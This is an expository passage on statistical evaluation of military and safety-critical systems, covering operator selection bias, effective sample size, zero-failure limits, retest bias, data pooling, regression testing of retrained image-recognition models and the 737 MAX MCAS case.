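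A system can fail an operational test without anyone being surprised, so these results are not a reliable measure of how far controlled tests mislead. The Defense Science Board found that developmental tests had frequently identified the reliability problems already, but programmes lacked the time or money to fix them. The officials who certified a system as ready usually knew the risk. Its report put most of the blame on how the Pentagon ran its programmes. In the 1990s most programmes had given up "reliability growth", the practice of testing from the start of development and correcting faults as they appeared. Between 1980 and 1988, programmes that used it had increased the time between failures fourfold on average.

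The high failure rate persisted after the inquiry. DOT&E reported that 75 of 135 systems (56%) met their reliability thresholds in operational tests between fiscal 1997 and 2013, compared with nearly 64% between 1985 and 1996, although it found no statistically significant trend in how close systems came to their thresholds. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, again put the share at about half in its assessment for 2015. The figure depends on which systems are counted. The National Research Council reported that only a third of major Army systems tested between 1997 and 2006 met their requirements. It also reported that half of the 52 systems DOT&E evaluated between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, and that the Pentagon cancelled none of them.

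Developmental results are still useful. An IDA survey found that programmes that set and met reliability criteria for entering the operational test were far more likely to reach the required reliability in it. One such criterion was a satisfactory reliability estimate from the last developmental test. Well-managed programmes may be more likely both to set criteria and to build reliable equipment, so the criteria may not explain all of the difference. Even so, the finding suggests that controlled tests can help predict the results of realistic ones to some extent.

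### What control is good for

Some control helps testers determine why a crew missed a vehicle, which is hard when light and terrain change together. Testers can separate the two effects by scheduling trials in both open ground and woodland, each by day and at dusk, while still letting the crews search and the opposing drivers hide as they like.

In 2013, DOT&E called uncontrolled "free play" indefensible as a test method. It wanted testers to set the conditions deliberately while operators and opposing forces reacted as they would in combat. Rapport, Balkcom and colleagues had made a similar point about naval training exercises in *System-Level Testing in Operational Environments* (1996). They wrote that for highly integrated systems, the lack of control over variables could make it impossible to estimate performance outside the exercise.

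Control also lets testers repeat a trial exactly. Between 2009 and 2015, the US Army compared camouflage patterns for its uniforms by showing soldiers photographs on computer screens and by running tests in the field. Mortlock, in *How much testing is enough?*, lists distance, background, movement, lighting and the pattern itself as the main influences on the scores. Photographs let researchers show every soldier the same scene in the same light, which is almost impossible outdoors. But a still photograph cannot show movement, so the Army also needed the field tests.

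An unrealistic trial can sometimes supply a measurement that a realistic one cannot. A US ballistic missile submarine might have to launch 24 missiles in quick succession while an automatic system moves water in and out of its ballast to hold its depth. The Navy could not demonstrate such a launch, so it relied on a simulation. Rapport and colleagues describe how crews gathered data for the simulation by firing some missiles with the sea valves closed, so that the depth system could not respond. No crew would launch that way in use, but these firings gave analysts the best data on the forces that a launch exerts on the submarine. The Navy also instrumented its missiles closely enough to trace sources of error even after a successful flight. A missile can land near its target because two errors cancel out, and the same errors might add up on another trajectory.

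The Navy's Self-Defense Test Ship has no crew aboard during tests, an artificial condition that allows a more realistic threat. Warships need to shoot down anti-ship missiles that have already come close, as two Iraqi Exocets did when they hit the USS Stark in 1987. Most tests of this ability are too dangerous on a crewed ship, because a missile that gets through, or debris from one that is shot down, could kill people. A test with sailors aboard would therefore have to keep the threat at a distance, and would leave out the close-range attacks the weapons are meant to stop.

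The Navy uses an uncrewed, remotely controlled test ship so that testers can send missiles into the close-in zone. The ship carries the actual radars, weapons and combat systems of some of the fleet's ships. In its 2013 report, DOT&E said that these tests had uncovered critical problems in the defences of amphibious assault ships and aircraft carriers that testers would not otherwise have found, and that the Navy had since corrected many of them. DOT&E also argued that the radar and combat system planned for a new version of the Navy's destroyers needed to be tested in the same way, against several missiles at once.

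Tests on an empty ship cannot measure how a tired crew reacts to an alarm, so the Navy still needs tests with sailors aboard. But a real missile matters more than a crew when testing whether the radar and guns can stop a missile at close range. A manned destroyer on a normal patrol would look more realistic, but observers would learn much less about its defences.

Computer models could in principle eliminate the danger, but DOT&E reported that the models had failed to reproduce the results of many of these live tests. The Navy still uses a set of linked models to extend live results to missiles that its ranges cannot supply. In its 2016 presentation, DOT&E explained how testers might check such a model against only four live events. They compare intermediate measurements, such as the distance at which the ship first detects each type of missile, and use regression to see whether the simulated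 and live results differ. This uses more information from each event than counting hits and misses, but a model could pass the check and still be wrong about a missile that has not been fired in a live test.

### What an operational test also misses

Operational tests have limits too. Testers have to simulate the firing of some weapons and observe safety and environmental restrictions. They can run only a selection of scenarios, on a few examples of the system. Above all, the tests are short. The National Research Council considers them poorly suited to finding problems caused by material fatigue, ageing or long exposure to the environment, because the equipment runs for only a tiny part of its intended life.

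A vehicle's treads or a machine gun's barrel may wear down noticeably during a test that records no failure. If testers measure the wear, analysts can use it to estimate when failures will begin. The National Research Council asks that reports to decision-makers separate results the test demonstrated directly from estimates that depend on a model, and show how much the estimates would change under other assumptions.

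Only records from service can fill the rest of the gap. In 1996, Rapport and colleagues found that most fielded systems had no formal test programme, so changes in their performance might go unnoticed. The Navy had fitted selected submarines with recorders that continuously stored up to 1,300 channels of sonar data for a whole deployment. Analysts then processed the data ashore to see what the equipment could have detected. The National Research Council later recommended that the Pentagon track performance in the field whenever a system's design, materials, manufacturing methods or suppliers change after the operational test.

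## What few operators and few trials can show

A test can also mislead because few people took part. Four trained operators flew the ten trials of the image-recognition aid. If they were better than ordinary crews, the score overstates how well those crews would do. Each operator flew two or three trials, so the ten results contain less information than results from ten different people would.

### Operators who are better than typical users

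A service can end up testing a system with unusually good operators without intending to deceive anyone. A commander who has to lend four people to a test will send reliable ones. They arrive rested, the developer coaches them on the new display, and an engineer stands nearby in case something goes wrong.

In its 1988 review, GAO found that the operators were not typical in four of the six operational tests it examined. Usually they were "golden crews", drawn from a pool with unusually high skill or experience. In some tests, the crews already knew the range or received cues that removed the element of surprise. Golden crews are probably at least as common in controlled trials, where no rule requires typical users.

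Two of the contractor's data-collection technicians repeatedly involved themselves in the test of the Aquila, an Army drone, despite warnings from service officials. At least once, a technician entered the crew area uninvited and advised the crew during a mission. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the contractor's involvement had broken the law. DOT&E had people monitoring the test on site, but they did not prevent the contractor's involvement.

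The choice of operators matters more when operators differ more. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. On average they caught 84% of the cancers, but individuals ranged from 63% to 97%. They correctly cleared an average of 64% of the women without cancer, with a range from 34% to 85%.

Some of that spread is luck. Each radiologist saw only about 30 cancers, so readers of identical ability could easily have scored anywhere between about 71% and 97%. But each also read about 170 mammograms from women without cancer, and if the readers had differed only by luck, nearly all of those scores would have fallen between 57% and 71%. The readers therefore did differ in how readily they raised a false alarm.

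Experience affected the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed cancers. The seven radiologists who did not routinely read mammograms found about the same share of cancers as the 21 who did (84% against 85%), but they cleared only 56% of the women without cancer, compared with 66% for the routine readers. If the army counted only the vehicles its crews found, expert and ordinary crews might look equally good, and the army would miss a large difference in false reports.

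Airport baggage screening shows a similar pattern. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports evidence that differences in screeners' sensitivity to threats are reliable over time. *XRIndex* describes a short questionnaire that partly predicts how well people detect threats in X-ray images. Someone who scores 5 on it is likely to judge 8.7 more bags in every 100 correctly than someone who scores −5. Although the questionnaire explained at most 7% of the variation in performance, an organiser could use something like it to choose operators and raise a test score by several points without changing the equipment.

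Comparing the best person with the worst can exaggerate these differences. Grant and Sackman famously claimed in 1967 that programmers' performance differed by 28 to 1, but *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) found that figure to be incorrect. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (Third Bit, 2022) describes another group in which the slowest Java user took 63 hours on a task that the fastest finished in 3.8. That is a ratio of about 17, but the 75th percentile time was only 2.55 times the 25th. The smaller ratio is more useful for a fielding decision, because most crews will be near the middle.

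Even moderate differences between operators can distort a small test. Suppose the true success rates of 20 operators average 70%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the commander sends the best four, their average will be about 86%. Flying a thousand trials with those four would give a very precise estimate of 86%, which would still be 16 points too high for the army's ordinary crews. Four operators chosen at random would give the right answer on average, although any particular four could easily be six points too high or too low.

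### Repeated trials by the same operator

An operator who finds one vehicle because he reads the display well will probably find the next one for the same reason. Statisticians measure this tendency with the intraclass correlation, r. *Intraclass correlation coefficients for cluster randomized trials in care pathways*, a study of hospital treatment for heart failure, defines it as the variance between groups divided by the total variance, and here each operator is a group. If r is 0, two trials by one operator are no more alike than trials by two different people. If r is 1, all of an operator's trials have the same result, so those after the first add no information.

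Medical researchers face the same problem when they recruit many patients from each clinic. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the factor by which they must enlarge their sample, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of patients per clinic. Dividing by that factor shows how many independent trials a test is worth:

Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

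In a weapons test, n is the total number of trials and m the number per operator. The correction depends on m − 1 because each trial overlaps in information with all the others by the same person. For 100 trials shared equally among the operators, the formula gives:

| Operators | Trials each | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 45 | 29 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 69 | 53 | 27 |
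| 20 | 5 | 83 | 71 | 45 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If r is 0.3, 100 trials by four operators are worth about 12 independent trials, while 100 trials by 20 operators are worth about 45. Extra trials by the same four operators would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of operators divided by r, which is 4 / 0.3, or about 13.

A correlation of 0.3 is high. With an average success rate of 70%, it implies that operators' true rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, so many would succeed less than half the time and many others almost always. The radiologists' scores on women without cancer varied widely, but a rough estimate from their range suggests a standard deviation of about 12 points and a correlation of roughly 0.06.

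But the correlation can be very different for two parts of the same job. *Prevention of Malaria in Pregnancy with Intermittent Preventive Treatment*, a study of clinics in Mali, found a correlation of only 0.009 for whether women given a drug got the right number of tablets, which nearly all did. The correlation was 0.353 for whether staff watched the women take the drug, presumably because this depended on each clinic's habits. These figures are for clinics and do not carry over directly to drone operators, but they suggest that r will be higher for tasks that each crew does in its own way, such as deciding when to ignore the aid's marks.

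Trials can also be correlated for reasons other than sharing an operator. Trials on the same day share the weather, and trials with the same drone share any fault in its camera. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* (Medlin, Haman and colleagues, 2019) recommends statistical models that estimate the variation between groups separately from the variation within them. Its example, summarised in Mobility Engineering, is a drone's radar that has to locate ships to within 250 metres. The plan called for six days of flights spread over a month, and the errors clustered by day. An analyst who ignored the clustering could draw the wrong conclusion about the radar after two good days.

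Such a model can make comparisons within each day more precise, since both sides share the same weather. But it cannot make up for having only six days of data, and an estimate of how much operators vary will be very poor if it comes from four people. In the extreme case, there is only one group of operators. The National Academies, the parent body of the National Research Council, noted that because the Navy could afford to test only one battleship, it could not measure the effect of differences in training between crews.

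### What a run without failures shows

The army's operators succeeded in all ten trials, which makes it tempting to put the success rate at 100%. It is more useful to ask how bad the aid could be and still produce that result. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a lower limit:

95% lower limit on the success rate = 0.05^(1/n)

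For ten successes in ten trials, the limit is 0.74. An aid that failed in about a quarter of its trials would still have a one-in-20 chance of a perfect score. Showing a success rate of at least 0.90 takes 29 trials without a failure, 0.95 takes 59, and 0.99 takes 299. If one trial fails, showing 0.95 takes 93.

The returns from additional trials diminish quickly. In its report for 2016, DOT&E asked what value there is in firing an eleventh projectile after testers have fired ten at ten helmets. If none of the eleven penetrates, the last shot raises the formula's result from about 0.74 to 0.76.

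The limit is valid only if the trials are independent and have the same chance of success, or are random draws from the mix of conditions the army cares about. The testers must also have fixed the number of trials in advance and counted every one. The army's trials are probably not independent. With r at 0.3, ten trials by four operators give about as much information as seven independent ones, which lowers the limit to roughly 0.65.

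The limit also does not apply to conditions that nobody tested. The formula uses only the number of trials, so it gives 0.74 whether the vehicles stood in the open or under trees. If all ten stood in the open, the ten successes would be just as likely even if the aid failed every time under trees.

The same reasoning applies to reliability over time. If failures occur at a constant rate, a system must run without failure for about three times the required average time between failures to show with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. A 75-hour requirement therefore takes about 225 failure-free hours. Tests are often much shorter. DOT&E found that over three years, 13% of reliability requirements had planned tests shorter than the requirement itself.

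### The cost of comparing two versions

An army that has revised a system usually wants to know whether the new version is better. Suppose crews succeed 70% of the time with the old aid and 85% with the new one, which is a large improvement. The standard formula for the number of independent trials needed with each version is:

Trials per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

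Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 is for a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no difference. The 0.84 is for 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For rates of 70% and 85%, the formula gives about 118 trials with each version, or 236 in all.

Ten trials per version are therefore almost useless for this purpose. If the old aid succeeded in seven trials and the new one in all ten, the difference could easily be due to chance, because three failures distributed at random among 20 trials would all land on the same version about 21% of the time. If each operator flies five trials and r is 0.3, the requirement rises from 118 trials per version to about 260.

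Testers need fewer trials if the same crews fly both versions on matched tasks, because differences in skill then largely cancel out. DOT&E planned such "matched pairs" to compare the F-35 fighter with the aircraft it was replacing. But if all the crews fly the old version first, what they learn about the range and the opposing force will bias the comparison in favor of the new one.

The National Academies raised this problem with the Army's test of the Stryker armoured vehicle. Its reviewers suggested using four separate groups, one with the Stryker, one with the older equipment, and a different opposing force for each. Another suggestion was to alternate the teams between the two systems from one run to the next. Using separate groups brings back the differences between them, but the reviewers thought these would probably matter less than learning.

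Measuring more than success or failure also reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose success means reporting a vehicle within a minute. If the testers record how long each report took, and the times roughly follow a bell curve with the same spread for both versions, about 60 trials per version will detect the same improvement. Pass-or-fail scoring needs 118 because it counts a report after five seconds the same as one after 59. DOT&E made a similar argument about a new naval radar. The Navy had written the radar's original requirement as a probability, and checking it would have taken hundreds of stand-ins for ballistic and cruise missiles, so DOT&E proposed measuring times and ranges. The Navy adopted similar measures.

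Officials who skip this work may see improvements that did not happen. The Navy ran a programme to improve the reliability of an underwater vehicle that towed a mine-hunting sonar. In 2013, officials told Congress that tests had shown reliability "substantially exceeding requirements". DOT&E calculated that the version then in testing averaged 31.3 hours between mission failures, less than half the required 75. It later compared three successive versions and found no statistical evidence that reliability had improved. The Navy cancelled the programme in 2016.

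### Retesting until a pass

A perfect score is also weaker evidence if earlier attempts failed. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of passing a test on each attempt. Its chance of failing three times in a row is 0.7³, or 34%, so it has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. With five attempts, that chance rises to 83%, even though the system has not improved. If the sponsor presents only the successful attempt, the result looks the same as a first-time pass.

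This also undermines the lower limit for a run without failures. An aid with a true success rate of 0.74 has a 5% chance of ten successes out of ten. If the organisers would have repeated a failed series up to twice, the chance of at least one perfect series rises to 14%. To keep the risk at 5% over three attempts, each series would have to be 14 trials long.

A developer who repairs a fault should test the system again, and the later result is evidence about a different version. Repeating a test can mislead when nothing relevant has changed, or when the repair fixed one fault and the sponsor credits it with the whole improvement. Anyone judging the army's ten trials should ask how many other series were run, what changed between them and who decided when to stop.

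Sponsors can get a similar effect without flying again. GAO's 1988 review found that some analysts had removed valid data from their calculations or lowered the performance criteria after collecting the data. Each new way of calculating the score gives a failed test another chance to pass. Writing down the criteria and the maximum number of attempts beforehand removes most of this freedom.

### Spreading trials over conditions

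Trials are expensive, so testers need to learn more than one thing from each. In a designed experiment, they vary several conditions together according to a plan, as in the earlier example of trials over open ground and woodland, each by day and at dusk. If the army also tests two workloads (searching only, or searching while handling radio traffic), there are eight combinations, and four trials of each take 32 flights.

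All 32 flights then help to answer each question. To see how much woodland matters, the army compares the 16 flights over woodland with the 16 over open ground, with light and workload balanced across the two groups. It can regroup the same flights to study light or workload. Changing one condition at a time would take 64 flights to compare groups of the same size, with 16 in a baseline condition and 16 for each of the three changes. That approach would also never put a crew over woodland at dusk, where the aid may do worse than either condition alone would suggest.

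The plan also has to set which operators fly which trials. If the four best operators fly all the woodland trials, their skill will hide the effect of the trees. Sixteen operators could instead fly twice each, once over each terrain, with half of them starting over woodland. That would cancel most of the differences in skill and learning when the army compares terrains. Sixteen operators would also represent ordinary crews much better than four flying eight times each.

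Four trials in each combination of a designed experiment are enough to compare averages, but they give little information about any one combination. Even four successes in four trials support a lower limit of only 0.47 on the probability of success. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) gives an example with 36 possible scenarios, combining four threats, three types of engagement and three environments. The budget allowed at most 75 trials, or about two per scenario, and rising development costs put pressure on the programme to run fewer.

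Testers who cannot cover everything have to choose between more scenarios and more repetitions of each. The National Academies recommend deciding this by comparing how much results vary between repeated runs of one scenario with how much they vary between scenarios. If crews get nearly the same result every time over open ground but do far worse over woodland, another open-ground flight would add little information. The army should use that flight to test a kind of terrain that nobody has tried.

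Testers can also use statistics to resist cuts. Because of its budget, the Navy asked DOT&E to let it fire six long-range anti-ship missiles in a test instead of the agreed 12. The smaller plan left out important variations in target range and angle. It would also have produced too little information to detect differences between real flights and the computer model the Navy was relying on for the rest of the assessment. The director calculated that 12 was the minimum and refused to approve fewer, and the Navy accepted the decision.

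That worked because the office had the authority to refuse and the staff to do the analysis. After the recent staff cuts, GAO has warned that weapons are more likely to reach users with undocumented shortfalls, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). It did not identify a case where this had happened.

### Combining developmental and operational data

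Engineers may have run a system hundreds of times before its operational test. Ignoring those results seems wasteful, particularly when the operational test allows only ten trials. DOT&E has encouraged evaluators to consider all the available information on reliability, because operational tests are often too short to establish it on their own. In 1998, a National Research Council panel recommended authorising operational testers to combine earlier results with operational test data, provided that they justify each such analysis in detail. The National Academies' *Recommendations of Previous Relevant Reports of the Committee on National Statistics* reprints this recommendation.

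That condition matters because pooling the results assumes that both tests measured the same thing. Suppose the aid succeeds in 95 of 100 developmental trials and 6 of 10 operational ones. The pooled rate is 101 of 110, or 92%, which describes neither test and is high only because the engineers flew ten times as often. If the true rate in operational conditions were 95%, six or fewer successes in ten trials would occur in about one test in a thousand. The army should conclude that ordinary use is harder and not pool the results.

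A less obvious difference is more dangerous. If the operational crews had succeeded in eight of their ten trials, a standard statistical test would find no significant difference from the developmental rate of 95%. An analyst might then pool the results and report 103 successes in 110 trials, or 94%. But ten trials are too few to detect anything short of a very large gap. The true rate for ordinary crews could well be 80% or lower, and the pooled figure would hide the only evidence of it.

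Analysts can compromise by giving developmental trials less weight. If each counts as a tenth of an operational trial, the first example becomes 15.5 successes out of 20, or 78%. This is more cautious, but the answer depends heavily on the weight chosen, which is a guess unless the analyst can base it on the gaps observed in similar systems.

The National Research Council was less confident when it returned to the subject in its 2015 study. It encouraged attempts to combine the data but called them "difficult research problems" that researchers had explored in only a few individual cases. GAO had found in 1988 that some services combined data from disparate sources into overall estimates "of unknown meaningfulness".

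Pooling is easier to justify for the parts of performance that the change of setting does not affect. If the same software processes the same kind of video, its detection rate should not depend on who is watching the screen. The army could estimate that rate from hundreds of developmental flights and use the operational trials to measure how often ordinary crews notice a mark and report it correctly. Multiplying the two rates, separately for each kind of terrain, would give a better estimate than adding up all the successes.

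Even combat data need the same care, because they may cover only a narrow range of conditions. The Navy armed some of its KC-130J tanker aircraft with laser-guided missiles and used them in combat from 2010 without a formal operational test. When it gave the system a new targeting sensor, it proposed only a few live firings, arguing that combat had already proved the weapon. DOT&E found that the missiles had generally performed well in combat, but nearly all the data came from daytime attacks on stationary targets from one altitude. The Navy then began working with DOT&E on a new test design that would cover night attacks, moving targets and other altitudes.

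## Testing a system that has been revised

A change seldom makes all earlier evidence worthless, and repeating every test after every change would make fielding impractical. Many owners of revised systems are therefore partly right when they argue, as the Navy did about its tanker's new sensor, that past success makes a light test enough. But a change can break things that nobody meant to touch, so testers have to work out which old results still apply to the revised system.

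### From the change to the new tests

Testers first need a full record of what changed. The army in the running example knows that the developer retrained the image-recognition aid's model and simplified its display. The developer may also have updated the video decoder, lowered the confidence threshold for marking a vehicle, and rewritten the manual. Developers can easily leave out small changes like these when they describe a revision, so testers should compare the two versions' files rather than rely on the description.

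They can then do a change-impact analysis, which means tracing what each item on the list could affect. A larger recognition model needs more computing power, which drains the control station's battery faster and may shorten a patrol. A simpler display may help crews notice marks, but it may also remove information they used to judge when to doubt one. A test that measured only the detection rate would not detect either effect.

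The analysis also shows which earlier evidence the army can keep:

| Earlier evidence | After the revision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The camera and radio survive dust and vibration | Still holds | The hardware is the same |
| The battery lasts for a two-hour patrol | Measure again | The new model may need more computing |
| Detection rates over open ground and woodland | No longer hold | They describe the old model |
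| How quickly crews notice a mark | No longer holds | The display is different |
| Crews' complaints about the old aid | Useful as test cases, but not as failure rates | They show where the old model failed |

To verify that the repair worked, testers need cases on which the old version of the aid fails. The old version might also have found all ten vehicles on the prepared site. The army can check this cheaply by running both versions on the same recorded video.

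Regression tests repeat earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that worked has stopped working. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), guidance from an international forum of medical device regulators, treats them as part of testing a change. Under this guidance, a manufacturer should show that revised software meets the specification for the change and still meets other requirements the change might affect.

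A regression set has to be large to catch rare new failures. Suppose retraining breaks a random 1% of the cases that used to work. A set of 50 previously working cases has a 60% chance of including none of the broken ones, while a set of 300 has a 5% chance.

Recorded video cannot show how people will use the revised aid, so the army must repeat operational trials wherever the change affects users or the conditions they work in. The new display clearly affects users. If the developer had only replaced a leaking battery seal, a bench test might have been enough. The new trials should include some crews who have flown with the old aid, because they will bring habits from it. A crew that learned to ignore every mark near a farm may keep ignoring them after the aid has become reliable there.

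### Which upgrades need a new operational test

The older Pentagon instruction that DAU reproduces requires a service's operational test agency to test any upgrade in a fielded system's capability and any alteration that would "materially change system performance". The agency must also test an alteration that would pose a substantial risk of degrading fielded capabilities if it failed. Under that last provision, even a routine security patch that adds nothing crews would notice could need a test, because a fault in it could disable every control station at once.

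Live-fire testing has a similar rule, which covers modifications likely to have a significant effect on a system's survivability or lethality.

The revised aid falls under the upgrade rule because the developer retrained it to change its performance. The rule does not specify how large the new test must be, so the agency could run a short one that concentrates on woodland, tractors and the new display.

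The word "materially" is hard to apply because someone has to decide whether a change affects performance before running the test that would show whether it does. A programme office in a hurry also has an incentive to call the change maintenance. The army could reduce this problem by agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as treating a change as material if the two versions give different answers on more than 1% of its recorded scenes.

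DoD kept the principle that testing continues after fielding when it replaced the older instruction. Its manual for applying the newer one, Instruction 5000.98, to AI-enabled systems requires evaluation to extend into operations and sustainment (DoD, 2024).

### Why curing the known fault proves little

Developers naturally test a revision on the cases that caused the complaints. They need those cases to verify the repair, but the cases make the new version look better than it is, because the developers chose them for the old version's failures.

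Testing a revised system only on its predecessor's failures makes the revision look better than it is. Suppose the old aid was right on 900 of 1,000 recorded cases, and the developer tests the new one on the 100 that the old one got wrong. Suppose also that the new aid is wrong on 10% of cases too, but its errors are unrelated to the old aid's. It will get about 90 of the 100 right, and the developer can truthfully report that the revision fixed 90% of the known failures. But it will also get about 90 of the other 900 wrong, so the total number of errors will still be about 100. Two versions of a real model usually share many of their errors, which reduces the exaggeration but does not eliminate it.

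A repair can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. The easiest way to find more vehicles under trees is to lower the confidence level at which the aid marks an object, but it will then also mark more tractors by mistake. If testers put a vehicle in every scene and count only the vehicles the aid misses, the revision will look like a complete success.

Old faults can hide others, too. Crews switched off the first version of the aid within weeks, so it may rarely have run for six hours at a stretch. If the new version is good enough for crews to leave on, they may be the first to discover that it slows down as its memory fills. The Javelin's firing fault was likewise discovered only after the Army had made many other repairs.

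### Why retraining is hard to contain

Engineers usually divide conventional software into modules with defined inputs and outputs. If they change the code that converts map coordinates, they can list every other part of the program that uses it, retest those parts and skip most of the rest. The list may be incomplete, since modules can share memory and processor time, but it gives the engineers a sound reason to limit the tests.

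They cannot draw such a line inside a neural network, because the network computes all its answers from the same large set of numbers, called weights, and retraining may adjust any or all of them. Training the aid on thousands of pictures of vehicles under trees changes weights that it also uses to recognise vehicles on sand. DoD adds that several training runs on the same inputs can produce different models, so even retraining on the same data needs its own evidence.

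An impact analysis can still trace how a new model affects the battery or the display. Within the model, though, it cannot rule out any change after any retraining, so testers have to measure performance across the whole operational profile to find what changed.

The developer could limit the change by keeping the old model for open ground and using the new one only over woodland. That would keep most of the old test results valid, but the army would then have to test the software that decides which model to use, especially at the edge of a wood.

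### Counting the cases that get worse

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to what a revision has broken. Suppose testers run both versions of the aid on the same 1,000 cases, and the revision repairs 50 errors and adds 20:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%, yet 20 cases that used to work now fail. Machine-learning researchers call each of these a negative flip. Yan and colleagues, in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), define the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong:

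Negative flip rate = 20 / 1,000 = 2%

Testers could not have learned this from the two accuracy figures alone. They have to compare the versions case by case. A rise from 90% to 93% could involve no negative flips, if the revision only repaired 30 errors, or as many as 70, if every error the new version makes is on a case the old one got right.

McNemar's test uses that comparison to check whether the improvement could be luck. It ignores the cases on which both versions were right or both were wrong, and asks whether the remaining 70 are split more unevenly than chance would explain. With b repaired errors and c new ones, the statistic is:

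(b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 900 / 70 ≈ 12.9

If the two versions were equally accurate, a value above 3.84 would occur about one time in 20, and a value of 12.9 or higher about three times in 10,000. The revised aid is therefore very probably more accurate on cases like these. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, so twenty video frames of the same vehicle would count as little more than one case.

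The army might still be right to reject the revision. McNemar's test gives every error the same weight, and the new errors may do more harm than the old ones. If a new error does more than 2.5 times as much harm on average as one of the errors that were fixed, the 20 new errors outweigh the 50 repairs. That could easily happen, because crews have learned to check the old aid's work where it fails, and the new errors are in places where they have learned to trust it.

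The new failures may also be concentrated in one condition. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 cases were at dusk, and the old aid was right on 54 of them. If all 20 negative flips fall in that group and none of the repairs do, the success rate at dusk drops from 90% to 57%, even though the overall rate rises. A unit that flies mainly at dusk would be much better off with the old version.

Testers can find negative flips without checking every scene by hand. When the only question is whether a scene contains a vehicle, two versions that agree are either both right or both wrong, so a person has to check only the scenes on which they disagree, 70 out of 1,000 in this example. The army could compare the versions this way on months of stored video. But the video shows only what crews chose to film, and the comparison cannot reveal errors that both versions make.

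Research suggests that negative flips are a normal result of revising a model. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) compared successive models on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, and found that negative flips were prevalent. They can appear even when the training data stay the same. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how a model with a new architecture can make fewer errors than its predecessor, but on different cases.

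More data does not prevent the problem. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining a model on the old and new data together, the obvious way to update it, leads to a high negative flip rate. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) examines the flips that occur when developers add new categories, as the army might if it wanted the aid to recognise towed guns. These flips typically occur near the boundaries between categories, in cases that the old model was only just getting right. Testers can therefore add more borderline cases, such as half-hidden vehicles, to the regression set.

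These researchers also look for ways to train a new model to keep its predecessor's correct answers. The 2023 work blends the weights of the old and new models, aiming to match the new model's accuracy with as few flips as possible. Such methods may leave fewer regressions for a test to catch, but they do not guarantee that none remain. Counting flips can also miss some of the damage because, as the 2024 work points out, a new model may still classify an image correctly but have become easier to fool with a small, deliberate alteration. An adversary's camouflage might exploit such a weakness in the aid.

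### The Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers can also misjudge how much a change to conventional software will affect. The 737 MAX was a revision of an airliner in service since the 1960s, and its engines were larger and mounted further forward. Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Originally, MCAS acted only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the airflow.

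In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights. The crews lost control, and 346 people died.

Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the stabiliser movement as a familiar kind of fault and stop it with an existing procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in a September 2019 safety recommendation report. In simulator tests, Boeing's engineers had reproduced the uncommanded stabiliser movement but had not simulated a failed sensor as its cause. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The tests had therefore measured pilots' responses to only one of the several symptoms that the accident crews had to make sense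 of at once.

An earlier simulator test had suggested that the assumption was fragile. The House transportation committee's investigation, published in 2020, found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and that the company had classed such a delay as potentially catastrophic. Test pilots are not typical users, and an ordinary crew would have had less reason to expect the fault.

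In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, criticised how regulators had assessed the change. It reported that the documents submitted for certification did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It recommended judging every change by its effect on the whole aircraft, which would include the crew's response.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept the MAX grounded for 20 months. Its November 2020 review describes the repaired software, which compares two sensors, stops if they disagree, and acts only once for each event. Although the repair addressed the known fault directly, regulators also put airline pilots in simulators to measure their workload when things went wrong. In September 2020, authorities from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried out the proposed training with airline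 crews of varying experience. The FAA then required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft again. Airlines have been flying the MAX since late 2020, so the record of ordinary flights is now far larger than the simulator sessions could provide.

### The Autopilot remedy

Regulators tested the repair to the 737 MAX before passengers flew on the aircraft again. A car manufacturer, however, can send a software repair to millions of vehicles within days, and regulators usually find out afterwards whether it works.

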